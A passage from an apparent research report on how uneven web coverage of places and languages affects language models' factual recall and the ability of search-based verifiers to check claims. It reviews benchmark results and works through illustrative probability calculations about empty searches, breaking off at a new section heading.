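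Internet access predicted the amount of text better than wealth did. In the smaller corpus, the correlation between a country's population and its number of words was 0.39. It rose to 0.49 when Dunn and Adams adjusted population for internet use and fell to 0.28 when they adjusted it for GDP per person. The missing .com sites may partly explain the weak result for wealth, since the United States is rich but makes little use of its country domain.

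Server locations show an even larger gap. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers of 175,000 pages from C4, an English training corpus built from the April 2019 crawl. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, there were 340 on servers in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Some Nigerian pages were surely on American servers, so the true gap is smaller, but how much smaller can't be determined from the server data.

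*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets by Longpre and colleagues, in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%. In Dunn's larger corpus, South America excluding Brazil has 5.3% of the words. A region's share of the web can therefore differ greatly from its share of the datasets developers use.

### What is lost between the web and a verifier

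A training corpus is a stored collection of text from which a model learns. A live search index is the set of pages a search engine can return today. Verifiers that use Google depend on an index, so only some of the findings above apply to them. Gaps in news coverage affect both corpora and indexes, because neither can contain a report that nobody wrote.

The regional shares of Common Crawl probably carry over roughly, but not exactly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that a 2025 crawl broadly resembled the world's million most visited websites in language and subject, but had more German-language content and less adult content. This is mildly reassuring, although a verifier would not expect to find the Tolmeru clinic on popular sites.

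The filters developers apply to training data do not restrict a search engine. For the C4 dataset, they removed lines that did not end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that software rated less than 99% likely to be English. These filters would probably remove a short notice listing the Tolmeru clinic's opening hours. Together, the cleaning steps reduced 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text to 156 billion.

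One of C4's filters removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, including "sex", which could appear on a page about maternal health. Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the removed pages and found that only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual material, while other groups concerned medicine, science or law. The filter also removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% in the English the team associated with white Americans. A model trained on C4 would have seen less of this material, but a verifier could still find it through a search engine.

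When websites block crawlers, both training corpora and live search lose pages, but live search loses fewer. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and in 2025 tests the main AI companies' crawlers obeyed it. In September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, 6.5% blocked the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, and 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler.

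Blocking is more common among news outlets, especially among those rated highly factual. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The share was 55.4% among outlets that a media-rating site judged highly factual and 3.7% among those it judged least factual. These rates may not apply to small-town newspapers, which are unlikely to be among the world's most visited sites and may never have edited their robots.txt files.

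A paywall has a similar effect on a single article. The search engine may list the article, but the verifier receives only the headline and opening lines, which may lack the detail it needs.

When a local newspaper closes and its website goes offline, search engines eventually drop its articles, but an old crawl may still hold copies. Training corpora can also keep pages that crawlers can no longer collect. More than 20% of the older text that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled from an educational subset of FineWeb came from sites that had since blocked Common Crawl. A model may therefore have learned a true fact about Tolmeru from a page that no verifier can now retrieve.

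Other evidence is online but in a form that software reads badly. In *Africa-Papers*, Owusu (2026) extracted text from 844,807 research papers by African scholars or about Africa, including 198,240 on medicine and public health. Most of these papers were PDFs, and simple extraction tools can merge neighboring columns into nonsense. Owusu's software also discarded any file that yielded no more than 150 characters, which would include a scan saved only as an image. Optical character recognition can turn such a scan into text, but Dodge and colleagues note that it misspells some words and misses others. If the software reads "Tolmeru" as "Tolmeni", a search for the town will probably not find the document.

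Search ranking can hide even a page the verifier could read, especially when a better-known event produces many similar pages. Suppose a storm damaged the Tolmeru clinic in the same week as Cyclone Amphan, and one local website reported it. A vague query about storm damage to a clinic could match many of the 2,723 articles about the cyclone in India, and the verifier might keep ten of those and never see the local report.

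## Where models make more factual errors, and when search helps

A chatbot without a search tool answers from what it retained of its training text. Much of that text comes from the same Wikipedia articles, news sites and web crawls that cover some places much better than others. As one might expect, most tests find more errors about under-documented places, although the errors don't neatly follow the gaps in coverage.

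### The same questions about every country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 language models from 2023 on World Bank statistics. Each model had to give the values of 11 indicators, such as population, unemployment and maternal mortality, for about 200 countries, a total of 2,225 questions per model. The World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country, so the questions and the quality of the answer key barely change from country to country.

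They measured error as |a − b| / max(a, b), where a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. If a country has 400 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and the model answers 300, the error is 100/400, or 0.25. An answer of 800 would give 0.5. The error can't exceed 1, so huge overestimates count for less than they would in an ordinary percentage error.

The mean error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times as high. The World Bank's North America group contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, but Europe and Central Asia, with dozens of countries, had almost the same error, 0.321. Errors also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 in high-income countries to 0.480 in low-income ones. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 in mean error between their best and worst regions.

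Some of this gap may be due to the error formula. Carbon dioxide emissions per person were among the indicators with the largest disparities, and many poor countries emit very little. If the true figure is 0.1 tonnes and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. For a country that emits 15 tonnes per person, the same 0.1-tonne difference would give an error of less than 0.01.

The cause of the rest is uncertain. The models had probably seen World Bank data in training, since some cited the World Bank even though the prompt asked only for a number. In 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank, the mean error was 0.465, no lower than in the others. So a model may fail to learn a published figure that was in its training text, and an answer that names a source may not match that source. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text about each country matters a great deal, but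 they did not test this. Neither a country's population nor its GDP correlated well with the error.

### Newer tests of what models remember

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' knowledge of cities. The team made 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city from OpenStreetMap and Foursquare, two databases of mapped places. The questions covered which of several named places exists, how two places or roads relate (for example, whether they are close together), and attributes such as the length of a road. The table averages the scores of the seven models that the team tested on all six cities.

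| City | All questions | Random guessing | Questions on how places relate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% | 41.4% |
| Sucre, Bolivia | 42.3% | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% | 35.0% |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The team concluded that models hallucinate more about less represented cities. The models did hallucinate more about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than about New York, but they did worst on London, one of the most written-about cities in the world. The questions about how places relate fit the conclusion better, because the models scored lower on the three poorer cities, Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, than on any of the three richer ones. However, their scores on these questions for the poorer cities were worse than random guessing. The benchmark mostly shows that models know little about the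 street-level geography of any city, which makes differences between cities hard to interpret.

Accuracy on questions about which places exist was higher for Kabul than for London. A language model had invented the false options, and its invented names for Kabul may have been less convincing.

Error rates also vary between rich, English-speaking cities. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal problems, setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. The models had to name a relevant law and summarise it, and two qualified lawyers compared the summaries with the text of the law. They found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The lawyers were strict, counting even a reference to the wrong subsection as a minor error. For major errors alone, the rates were 24%,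 37% and 46%.

The Sydney results suggest that models make more errors about the laws of smaller jurisdictions. Errors appeared in 39.4% of the responses that cited Australia's national Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. These are only two laws, and housing questions had the highest error rates overall, so the subject may account for some of the difference. But Curran and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people write more about national laws than about state laws.

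*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) counted refusals instead of errors. It asked Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, for eight AI-related statistics, such as private investment and patents granted, for each of 213 countries and territories, making 1,704 questions in total. In 44.0% of its answers, the model responded that it had no data, and in 11.4% it gave a figure. Most of the rest were vague. Of the 30 places with the most refusals, ten were in Sub-Saharan Africa and none were in Western Europe.

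The audit shows where the model gave figures, but not where it was accurate, because it did not check whether the figures were right. The questions also asked for values for 2025, which was after the model's release, so a refusal was usually the best answer. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most figures, which suggests that the rankings are unreliable.

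Models do not always know less about non-Western countries. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee et al., 2025) tested eight models on wars, leaders, national parks and World Heritage sites in nine countries. Models sometimes knew more about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain. All nine countries are large, and the team took its lists of facts from English Wikipedia, so the test covered only well-documented subjects. Results might be very different for a subject such as a clinic in a small Indian town.

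A model can also give a correct answer about the wrong country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions that named no country, such as what the legal drinking age is. When the questions were in languages other than English, about half of the responses included the answer for the United States, compared with about 26% expected from chance overlap between countries' answers. The models often added the American answer to a correct local one, but in 6.5% of responses they gave the American answer instead of the local one.

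Checking against documents may not catch this kind of error. If a user in Tolmeru asks for the emergency number and the assistant replies "The emergency number is 911", a search will find many pages that support the sentence. The verifier has no basis for rejecting the claim unless it adds the country when rewriting it.

### Why search can help most with rare facts

Retrieval is most useful for facts that somebody has published but few people repeat. Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* with 14,000 questions about people and things of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Models did badly on the less popular subjects, and making them larger mostly improved their memory of popular ones. Retrieved text helped considerably with the unpopular subjects.

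A likely reason is that a fact usually has to appear many times in a model's training text before the model can recall it reliably. Curran and colleagues cite research by Kandpal and colleagues that found more hallucinations about entities that appear less often in that text. A search engine needs only one page. A model would probably not remember a single ministry notice about the Tolmeru maternity ward, but the notice would be enough for a verifier that found it.

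One of the 20 systems in WorldBench was a Cohere model with web search added. Search lowered the model's mean error from 0.416 to 0.231 and almost eliminated the disadvantage of poor countries. The gap between the best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, which is about what a random grouping of countries would give.

This was one model from 2023, and the conditions were unusually favourable because the World Bank publishes the answers for rich and poor countries in the same format on one well-known site. No such site exists for most facts about a district town.

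*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test, had mixed results. It contains 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories, such as how far apart two towns are or whether one area lies within another. The researchers ran nine models on a smaller English set of about 5,000 questions. Without retrieval, the models answered between 12.4% and 22.7% correctly, less than the 28.8% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

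The team then let the models run code and look up places in the databases that the questions came from. All nine beat 28.8%, with scores from 29.5% to 49.0%. With web search instead of the databases, scores ranged from 14.2% to 31.8%, and only Gemma-4-31B beat 28.8%. Seven of the nine did better with web search than from memory, one stayed about the same, and gpt-oss-20B did worse. Some of the improvement must come from the code, since many of the questions require calculation, but looking things up helped much more when the source was certain to contain the necessary facts.

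Without retrieval, eight of the nine models again scored higher on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by up to 5.8 percentage points. With access to the databases, four models did better on high-income countries and five on low-income ones. This agrees with the WorldBench result that retrieval can remove a geographical disadvantage, at least when the corpus covers the places being asked about.

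However, when the team put the correct facts in the prompt, all nine models did better on rich countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. The gap widened for all eight open-weight models, though supplying the facts should have narrowed it if the models had only lacked knowledge.

There are at least two possible explanations besides weak reasoning about unfamiliar places. The supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, so the models may have had more information to use. The answer key may also be less accurate for poor countries, because it has the same gaps as the maps. If OpenStreetMap lists two of a town's three clinics, a model that correctly answers three is marked wrong.

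Newer models do better when given the facts. Böckling and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model from 2026, 109 of the questions along with the correct facts, and it answered 73.4% correctly. The best of the other nine models scored 52.9% in the standard setup and 64.2% with extended reasoning. The sample is too small to show whether Fable is still wrong more often about poor countries. Because Fable was given the facts, the test also did not measure how much it remembers about those countries or how well it searches for information about them.

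### What web search changed for US counties

The United States is better documented than almost any other country, so it is a useful place to test whether search can find local facts. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from official statistics, local news stories and discussions on local Reddit forums. One question is about the year a research program began monitoring a glacier in Montana.

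The team tested 13 model configurations, two of which had web search. The table compares these two with the same models working from memory. Another language model graded the non-numerical answers and agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of 200. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 2% of the official figure.

| Model | Non-numerical, memory | Non-numerical, search | Numerical, memory | Numerical, search |
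|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

Search lowered GPT-4.1's score on non-numerical questions by 11.4 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.3. The paper gives Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, but that figure matches a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that scored 43.2% without search. On numerical questions, GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing.

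GPT-4.1's loss is too large to be chance. In *LocalBench* (2025), the extended version of the paper, the 95% confidence interval is 46.1% to 47.7% without search and 35.2% to 38.0% with it. Part of the loss came from skipped questions, since the model answered every non-numerical question from memory but only 92.9% of them with search. Skipped questions account for at most 7.1 of the 11.4 points lost, even if the model would have answered them all correctly from memory. For the rest, the model must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones after searching.

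Gao and colleagues suggest that some models are bad at filtering out irrelevant pages. They also point out that search engines index small local outlets and forums poorly. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, because a model that answers wrongly might have misread the right page or never received it.

Search improved GPT-4.1's results on numerical questions, which fits the case for retrieval. Few models would memorise how many public libraries a particular county has, but an official table gives the number. Even with search, though, GPT-4.1 got more than five out of six of these questions wrong. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may search much better.

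Every question in LocalBench came from a document that supplied the right answer, so the benchmark leaves out events that no newspaper, agency or forum recorded. Its results therefore show that search can fail even when a published source exists, and its scores probably overstate how well the same models would do on local facts in general. The averages also combine urban, suburban and rural counties, so they do not show whether search helped least in the places with the least local news.

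### When the model and the verifier have the same gaps

The model that writes an answer (the generator) and the verifier rely on overlapping text, because search engines index many of the pages that go into training data. If hardly anyone has written about Tolmeru, the generator is more likely to be wrong about its clinic, and the verifier is less likely to find a page that reveals the mistake.

The share of claims that are undetected errors is the generator's error rate multiplied by the verifier's miss rate, so when both rates rise, it rises faster than either. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of a generator's claims about well-documented places are false and the verifier misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of the claims are undetected errors. If 30% of the claims about under-documented places are false and the verifier misses 40% of those errors, the share is 12%. The error rate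 is three times as high and the miss rate four times as high, so undetected errors are twelve times as common.

Testing the generator and verifier separately can hide the problem. With the same invented figures, a developer who tested the generator on equal numbers of claims about both kinds of place would find that 20% were false. Testing the verifier on equal numbers of false claims about each kind would show that it misses 25% of them. Multiplying these rates suggests that 5% of claims are undetected errors, but the actual rate would be 6.5%, and almost all of those errors would concern under-documented places.

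Researchers have measured several parts of this argument, but mostly separately. WorldBench shows that models recall facts about poor countries less accurately, and studies of Wikipedia, news and web crawls show that there is less text about many of these countries. Mallen and colleagues link recall errors to the obscurity of the subject. But none of these studies ran a generator and a verifier on the same claims and counted how often both failed for each place. The claim that they fail together is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Tests of fact-checking by region come closer, because they at least measure how a verifier's accuracy varies by place.

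A model's memory and its search results also overlap only partly. Cohere's model was much less accurate about poor countries from memory but almost equally accurate everywhere with search, so the two had different gaps in that test. Some text is also available to only one of them, such as a page published after the model's training ended or one that blocked crawlers after the model was trained on it.

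The risk of shared errors is probably greatest when the verifier relies on its own memory. EAVer, for example, judges claims without documents when it is confident about them. If the verifier learned from much the same text as the generator, it may be confident about the same false claims, so it won't look for pages that could correct them.

How often this happens depends on how well the verifier's confidence predicts whether it is correct. On the non-numerical LocalBench questions, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its correctness was 0.43 for GPT-4o, but −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without search. A verifier with confidence like Gemini's would skip the search about as often for wrong local claims as for right ones. Consistency across repeated answers may be a better guide. Curran and colleagues asked each legal question ten times and found that the more often a model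 repeated exactly the same response, the less likely that response was to contain an error. They tested this only on the laws of three large cities, so it may not hold for places that models know much less about.

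## When evidence exists but is not found or understood

Suppose the Tolmeru district council did announce the maternity ward on its website in 2019, in the local language and its non-Latin script, and the notice is still online. A user asks about the clinic in English and the assistant answers in English, so the verifier has to check an English sentence against a page that shares almost no words with it. The verifier could write a query that doesn't match the notice, the search engine could rank the notice too low, or the verifier could find the page and misread it. The verdict would usually be "insufficient", the same as if the council had never published anything.

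### Names in different scripts

The town's name is the most distinctive word in the claim, but other writers might spell "Tolmeru" as "Tholmeru" or "Tolmeroo" in Latin letters. The council's notice uses none of these spellings, so a search tool that matches words exactly would miss it. Many newer tools instead use embeddings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and the tool returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In principle, this can match texts across languages and scripts.

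In *Lost in Transliteration*, Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025) converted Chinese and Russian queries into Latin letters, as many people do when typing, and used them to search documents in the original script. They scored each query by the position of the first relevant result: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on, with 0 if none of the top ten results was relevant. With the multilingual embedding model BGE-M3, the average score fell by 97% for Chinese and 49% for Russian. Training the model on an even mix of both kinds of query recovered nearly all of the Russian loss and over half of the Chinese loss, but Chinese queries in Latin letters still did very badly on a separate collection of news articles. A verifier that respells one name but gets the other words right should see a smaller drop, since these tests converted the whole query.

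Software that respells names automatically only partly solves this problem. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested five such schemes on names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The schemes produced the established Latin spelling for at most 4.5% of the names.

The same team asked language models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected nearly all the false pairs in both scripts. A verifier that missed such matches would dismiss a useful page as being about someone else. Gemma-2-2b, an even smaller model, accepted 91.8% of the true pairs in Devanagari but also about three quarters of the false ones. These questions test whether a model knows a person's aliases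 as well as whether it can read the script, so error rates are probably lower for simple respellings.

Even a perfect respelling shows only that two strings could be the same name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark about people in the Mongol world, points out that respelling can't establish that both strings refer to the same person. Similarly, a verifier that finds a town called "Tolmeru" in another script still needs the district or province to rule out another town with the same name.

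### Choosing a language to search in

The next decision is which language to search in. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 puzzles that require searching in at least two languages, because some of the necessary names exist in neither English nor Chinese. One puzzle leads to the town of Čelinac through a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The team tested ten recent models with a search tool, giving each puzzle in three languages. Averaged across the three versions, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the least at 33.8%.

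Searching only in English or in the language of the question accounted for just 5.8% of the errors that the team could classify. In 22.2%, the models switched to the wrong language, and in 37.8% they searched in some of the necessary languages but not all. Ordinary claims should be easier to check, because the team had removed any puzzle that a search in one language could solve. Still, a verifier that can identify Tolmeru's country may be unable to identify which of that country's languages the council uses.

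Translating every query into English is a common shortcut, and it often works. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, measured how often the right passage was among the top 50 results. Translation raised the rate from 13.4% to 23.6% for Arabic questions and from 15.6% to 24.8% for Korean ones. English Wikipedia held the right passage for 73% of the test questions, while none of the six other languages they compared held it for more than 1.4%. Translation helped because the answers were mostly in English, so it would make a notice that exists only in Tolmeru's language harder to find.

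### Whether ranking favours English

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, translated retrieved documents into different languages and measured how far each translation rose in the search ranking. Documents rose most when translated into the query's language or into English. For French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish queries, English translations rose further than translations into the query's own language.

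In the 2026 study, the same two researchers and their colleagues used a regression to remove the effects of how much text each language has and where the answers are. Most of the English advantage disappeared, and they concluded that retrievers fundamentally prefer documents in the language of the query. Their figures only partly support this. After the correction, the query's own language ranked first for four of the eight languages, but English still ranked first for French, Italian and Spanish. An English query puts the Tolmeru notice at a disadvantage under either explanation.

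Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured that disadvantage in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*. They took a fixed collection of documents with English questions and translated the supporting documents into 11 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, leaving some in English for comparison. The facts stayed the same, so any loss in performance had to come from the change of language or from translation errors.

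The best system tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a strong embedding model, found 72.8% of the supporting documents in the original collection. When each question had all its evidence in one assigned language, the system found 53.8% of them, and its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%. With a search tool that matched words instead of embeddings, the share of documents found fell from 51.1% to 18.5%. The system searched more often when the evidence was in other languages, but the extra searches did not make up for the loss.

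### AfrIFact and the search for African-language documents

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested finding, reading and judging evidence in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The dataset has 18,256 claims. For health, annotators wrote 848 English claims from 93 World Health Organization articles, and translators translated the claims and articles into all ten African languages. For culture and news, annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia articles and news stories in their own languages.

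The first task was to find the right document for a claim. The score for this task runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Health documents were the hardest to find. The best average score for the African languages was 0.222 on health, compared with 0.532 on culture and news.

Much of that difference comes from the scoring. For health claims, the tool had to return the article in all 11 languages, but for culture and news it only had to find documents in the claim's own language. A tool that always ranked the own-language health article first but found none of the translations would score only about 0.22. When the team counted only the own-language article, health was still harder, but by a much smaller margin. The model that scored 0.532 on culture and news then scored 0.421 on health.

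That model, a version of multilingual-e5-large, scored 0.113 on health when all translations counted. It would have scored about 0.09 from the own-language articles alone, so it found very few of the translations. This is the more worrying result for Tolmeru, where the only evidence is in a different language from the claim.

In the second task, the tool was given the right document and had to pick out the sentences that settled the claim. The health articles have the same content in every language, so they allow a fair comparison. On these, the best score in English was 0.788, while the best average for the African languages was 0.407. On culture and news, the African average reached 0.542, and plain word matching beat every embedding model. Shona scored 0.796, higher than English. Larger embedding models were barely better than small ones at this task.

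The third task was to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The paper's reported gains of up to 43% and 26% are percentage points of accuracy, both for AfriqueQwen-14B, a model with extra training on African languages. Without examples in the prompt, it labelled 33.7% of the African-language health claims correctly, about what random guessing would achieve with three equally common labels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) raised this to 77.3%, a gain of 43 points. Fine-tuning the model instead, by training it further on examples of the task, raised accuracy from 33.7% to 60.0%, a gain of 26 points.

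Without examples, the model also scored only 33.2% in English, so language was not the main reason for its low scores. It seems to have given almost every claim the same label. With three examples its English score rose to 92.3%, so the examples must have taught it mainly how to do the task. The remaining 15-point gap between English and the African average is a better estimate of the language problem. Accuracy was lowest in Wolof (55.0%) and Twi (58.2%), which have the least web text of the ten African languages.

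The gap was smaller for GPT-5.2, a stronger model from late 2025. Given the whole health article, it labelled 82.5% of the African-language claims and 88.3% of the English ones correctly. The team ran the three tasks separately, so the results do not show how often a complete verifier would reach the right verdict on an African-language claim.

### Reading evidence in another language

Lu and colleagues tested reading separately from search by giving three of their models all the supporting documents. The models answered 90.4% to 94.7% of the questions correctly when the evidence was in English. Accuracy fell by 3.9 to 12.8 points when the evidence was translated. Search was a much bigger problem. The models scored 65 to 75 points higher when they were given the translated documents than when they had to find them.

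A model may also overlook a foreign-language page that is among its results. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) gave six open-weight models an English question, several documents and a sentence, and tested whether each model cited the document that supported the sentence. With the other documents in English, correct citations fell by 12 to 38 points when the supporting document was in Swahili instead of English, and by 4 to 14 points when it was in French. The Swahili versions came from Google Translate, so clumsy translation may account for some of the difference.

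Models can also make more mistakes when the evidence is in a different language from the question or claim. *MLAIRE* (2026) found that models answered non-English questions less accurately from English passages than from passages with the same meaning in the question's language. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether a social media post matched an existing fact-check. The models' average macro F1 score, which gives matches and non-matches equal weight, was 67.2 out of 100 when the post and the fact-check shared a language and 61.0 when they did not.

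### Translation as a partial repair

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models good evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence was a professional fact-check of the claim, from which another language model had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Shah also tested the Greek and Romanian claims after machine translation into English.

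| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |

Translation closed 71% of Llama's gap between Greek and English and 53% of its gap between Romanian and English. Qwen, which started with smaller gaps, gained only 4 points in Greek and 8 in Romanian. Translation therefore seems to help most when the model is weak in the original language. The claims differed between languages, so some of the remaining gap may not be due to language.

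The scores are also a poor measure of overall accuracy. None of the claims had "supported" as the right label, and Shah counted a verdict as correct only if it was "refuted", so a model that answered "refuted" every time would have scored 100%. Shah reports scoring only the claims whose right label was "refuted", but German had 109 of those, and 70.53% corresponds to 134 out of 190. The percentages may therefore be the share of all claims that the model called "refuted", rightly or not. Both models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may read Greek and Romanian far better.

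Shah then deliberately damaged the evidence. Deleting relevant sentences lowered Llama's English score from 80.0% to 55.8%, while altering details in them at the same level of severity lowered it to 22.1%, and heavier alteration lowered it to 16.8%. Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, because an edited article might no longer contradict the claim. Still, the result suggests a risk in translating evidence. If the translation software changes 2019 to 2016 in the Tolmeru notice, the verifier could reject a true claim, whereas if it drops the sentence with the date, the verifier is more likely to return "insufficient".

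### When the local page is too short

A verifier can find the right page, translate it well and still learn little from it. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim et al., 2024) adapted FActScore to nine languages and tested whether Wikipedias in other languages could replace the English one as the reference corpus. The study used machine-written biographies of 157 people that human annotators had already checked. Its software translated each person's non-English Wikipedia articles into English, then scored the biographies against them.

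The automated scores were close to the human ones when the software used English Wikipedia. They were less accurate with French, Spanish and German articles, and least accurate with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. The error grew roughly linearly as articles got shorter, probably because shorter articles leave out true facts, which the software counts as unsupported.

Combining articles from several languages helped. The error was close to zero with all the non-English articles combined, and about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the Asian-language articles combined. But Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help when a subject has only one short article, which is the most a town like Tolmeru is likely to have. Methods that use no documents avoid this problem, but the team notes that they are often less accurate.

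### Telling a failed search from missing documents

In a benchmark, researchers know which document holds the answer, so they can trace a verifier's error by giving it that document. If its verdict is then right, the search had failed. If the verdict is still wrong, the verifier misread or misjudged the document. Lu and colleagues' test with supplied documents works this way.

For a live claim, nobody may know whether a document exists. The verifier can search again with other spellings of the name, in the local language and script, and on the council's website. If one of these searches finds the notice, the earlier searches missed it. If none does, the notice may still exist, with a likelihood that depends on how often the verifier finds pages of that kind.

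A developer could measure how often a verifier finds existing evidence by collecting, say, 100 council notices in one language, writing an English claim from each, and counting how many of the notices the verifier finds. Let r be the share it finds and c the probability, before any search, that a notice about the claim exists online. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the notice exists is c(1 − r) / (1 − cr).

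In an invented example where c is 50%, an empty search lowers the probability that the notice exists to about 9% if the verifier finds 90% of such notices. If it finds only 40%, the probability is still about 38%, so the empty search is weak evidence that the notice doesn't exist. The true probability may be higher, because the developer's 100 notices are ones that somebody managed to find, and they are probably easier to find than most.

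A record of the searches also helps. Zeng and colleagues logged the language of every query and every page their models opened, so they could tell a model that never searched in the right language from one that did but missed the evidence. With such a log, a reviewer could see that a verifier had returned "insufficient" for the Tolmeru ward after ten searches in English and none in the local language, and could run the missing search before treating the notice as nonexistent.

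## What a verdict means when no evidence is found

If all of a verifier's searches for the Tolmeru notice find nothing, the developer must decide how to treat the claim about the maternity ward. An empty search can be a good reason to doubt a claim or almost no reason at all, depending on how likely the verifier was to find support if the claim were true.

### The same empty search in two places

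Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims about a well-documented place and 1,000 about an under-documented one, and 80% of the claims about each are true. Let s be the chance that the verifier finds support for a true claim, and let r now be the chance that it finds evidence against a false one. For the well-documented place, s is 0.9 and r is 0.6. For the under-documented place, s is 0.3 and r is 0.1.

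These numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that retrieval never matches a claim to the wrong page, such as one about another town instead of Tolmeru, and therefore that every supported claim is true and every refuted claim is false.

| Outcome per 1,000 claims | Well-documented place | Under-documented place |
|---|---:|---:|
| True, and the verifier finds support | 720 | 240 |
| False, and the verifier finds a contradiction | 120 | 20 |
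| True, and the verifier finds nothing | 80 | 560 |
| False, and the verifier finds nothing | 80 | 180 |

The verifier finds nothing for 16% of the claims about the well-documented place and 74% of those about the under-documented one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a claim is true. If p is the share of all claims that are true, then

P(true | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

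For the well-documented place, an empty search lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08), or 0.50. For the under-documented place, it lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.18), or about 0.76. An empty search is therefore a real warning about the first claim but gives almost no information about the second.

In terms of odds, the same rule says that a claim starts at 4 to 1 in favor of being true, and an empty search multiplies those odds by (1 − s) / (1 − r). That factor is 0.25 in the well-documented place and 0.78 in the under-documented one. If s and r were equal, an empty search would leave the odds unchanged.

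Models tend to make more errors about places with little text, so assuming the same truth rate in both places is generous. If only 60% of the claims about the under-documented place were true, a claim with no evidence would be true with probability 0.54. That is almost as low as in the well-documented place, but the search would have lowered it by only six percentage points. A reviewer would have good reason to distrust the claim, but mainly because of the assistant's poor record on such places.

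### Flagging, passing or abstaining

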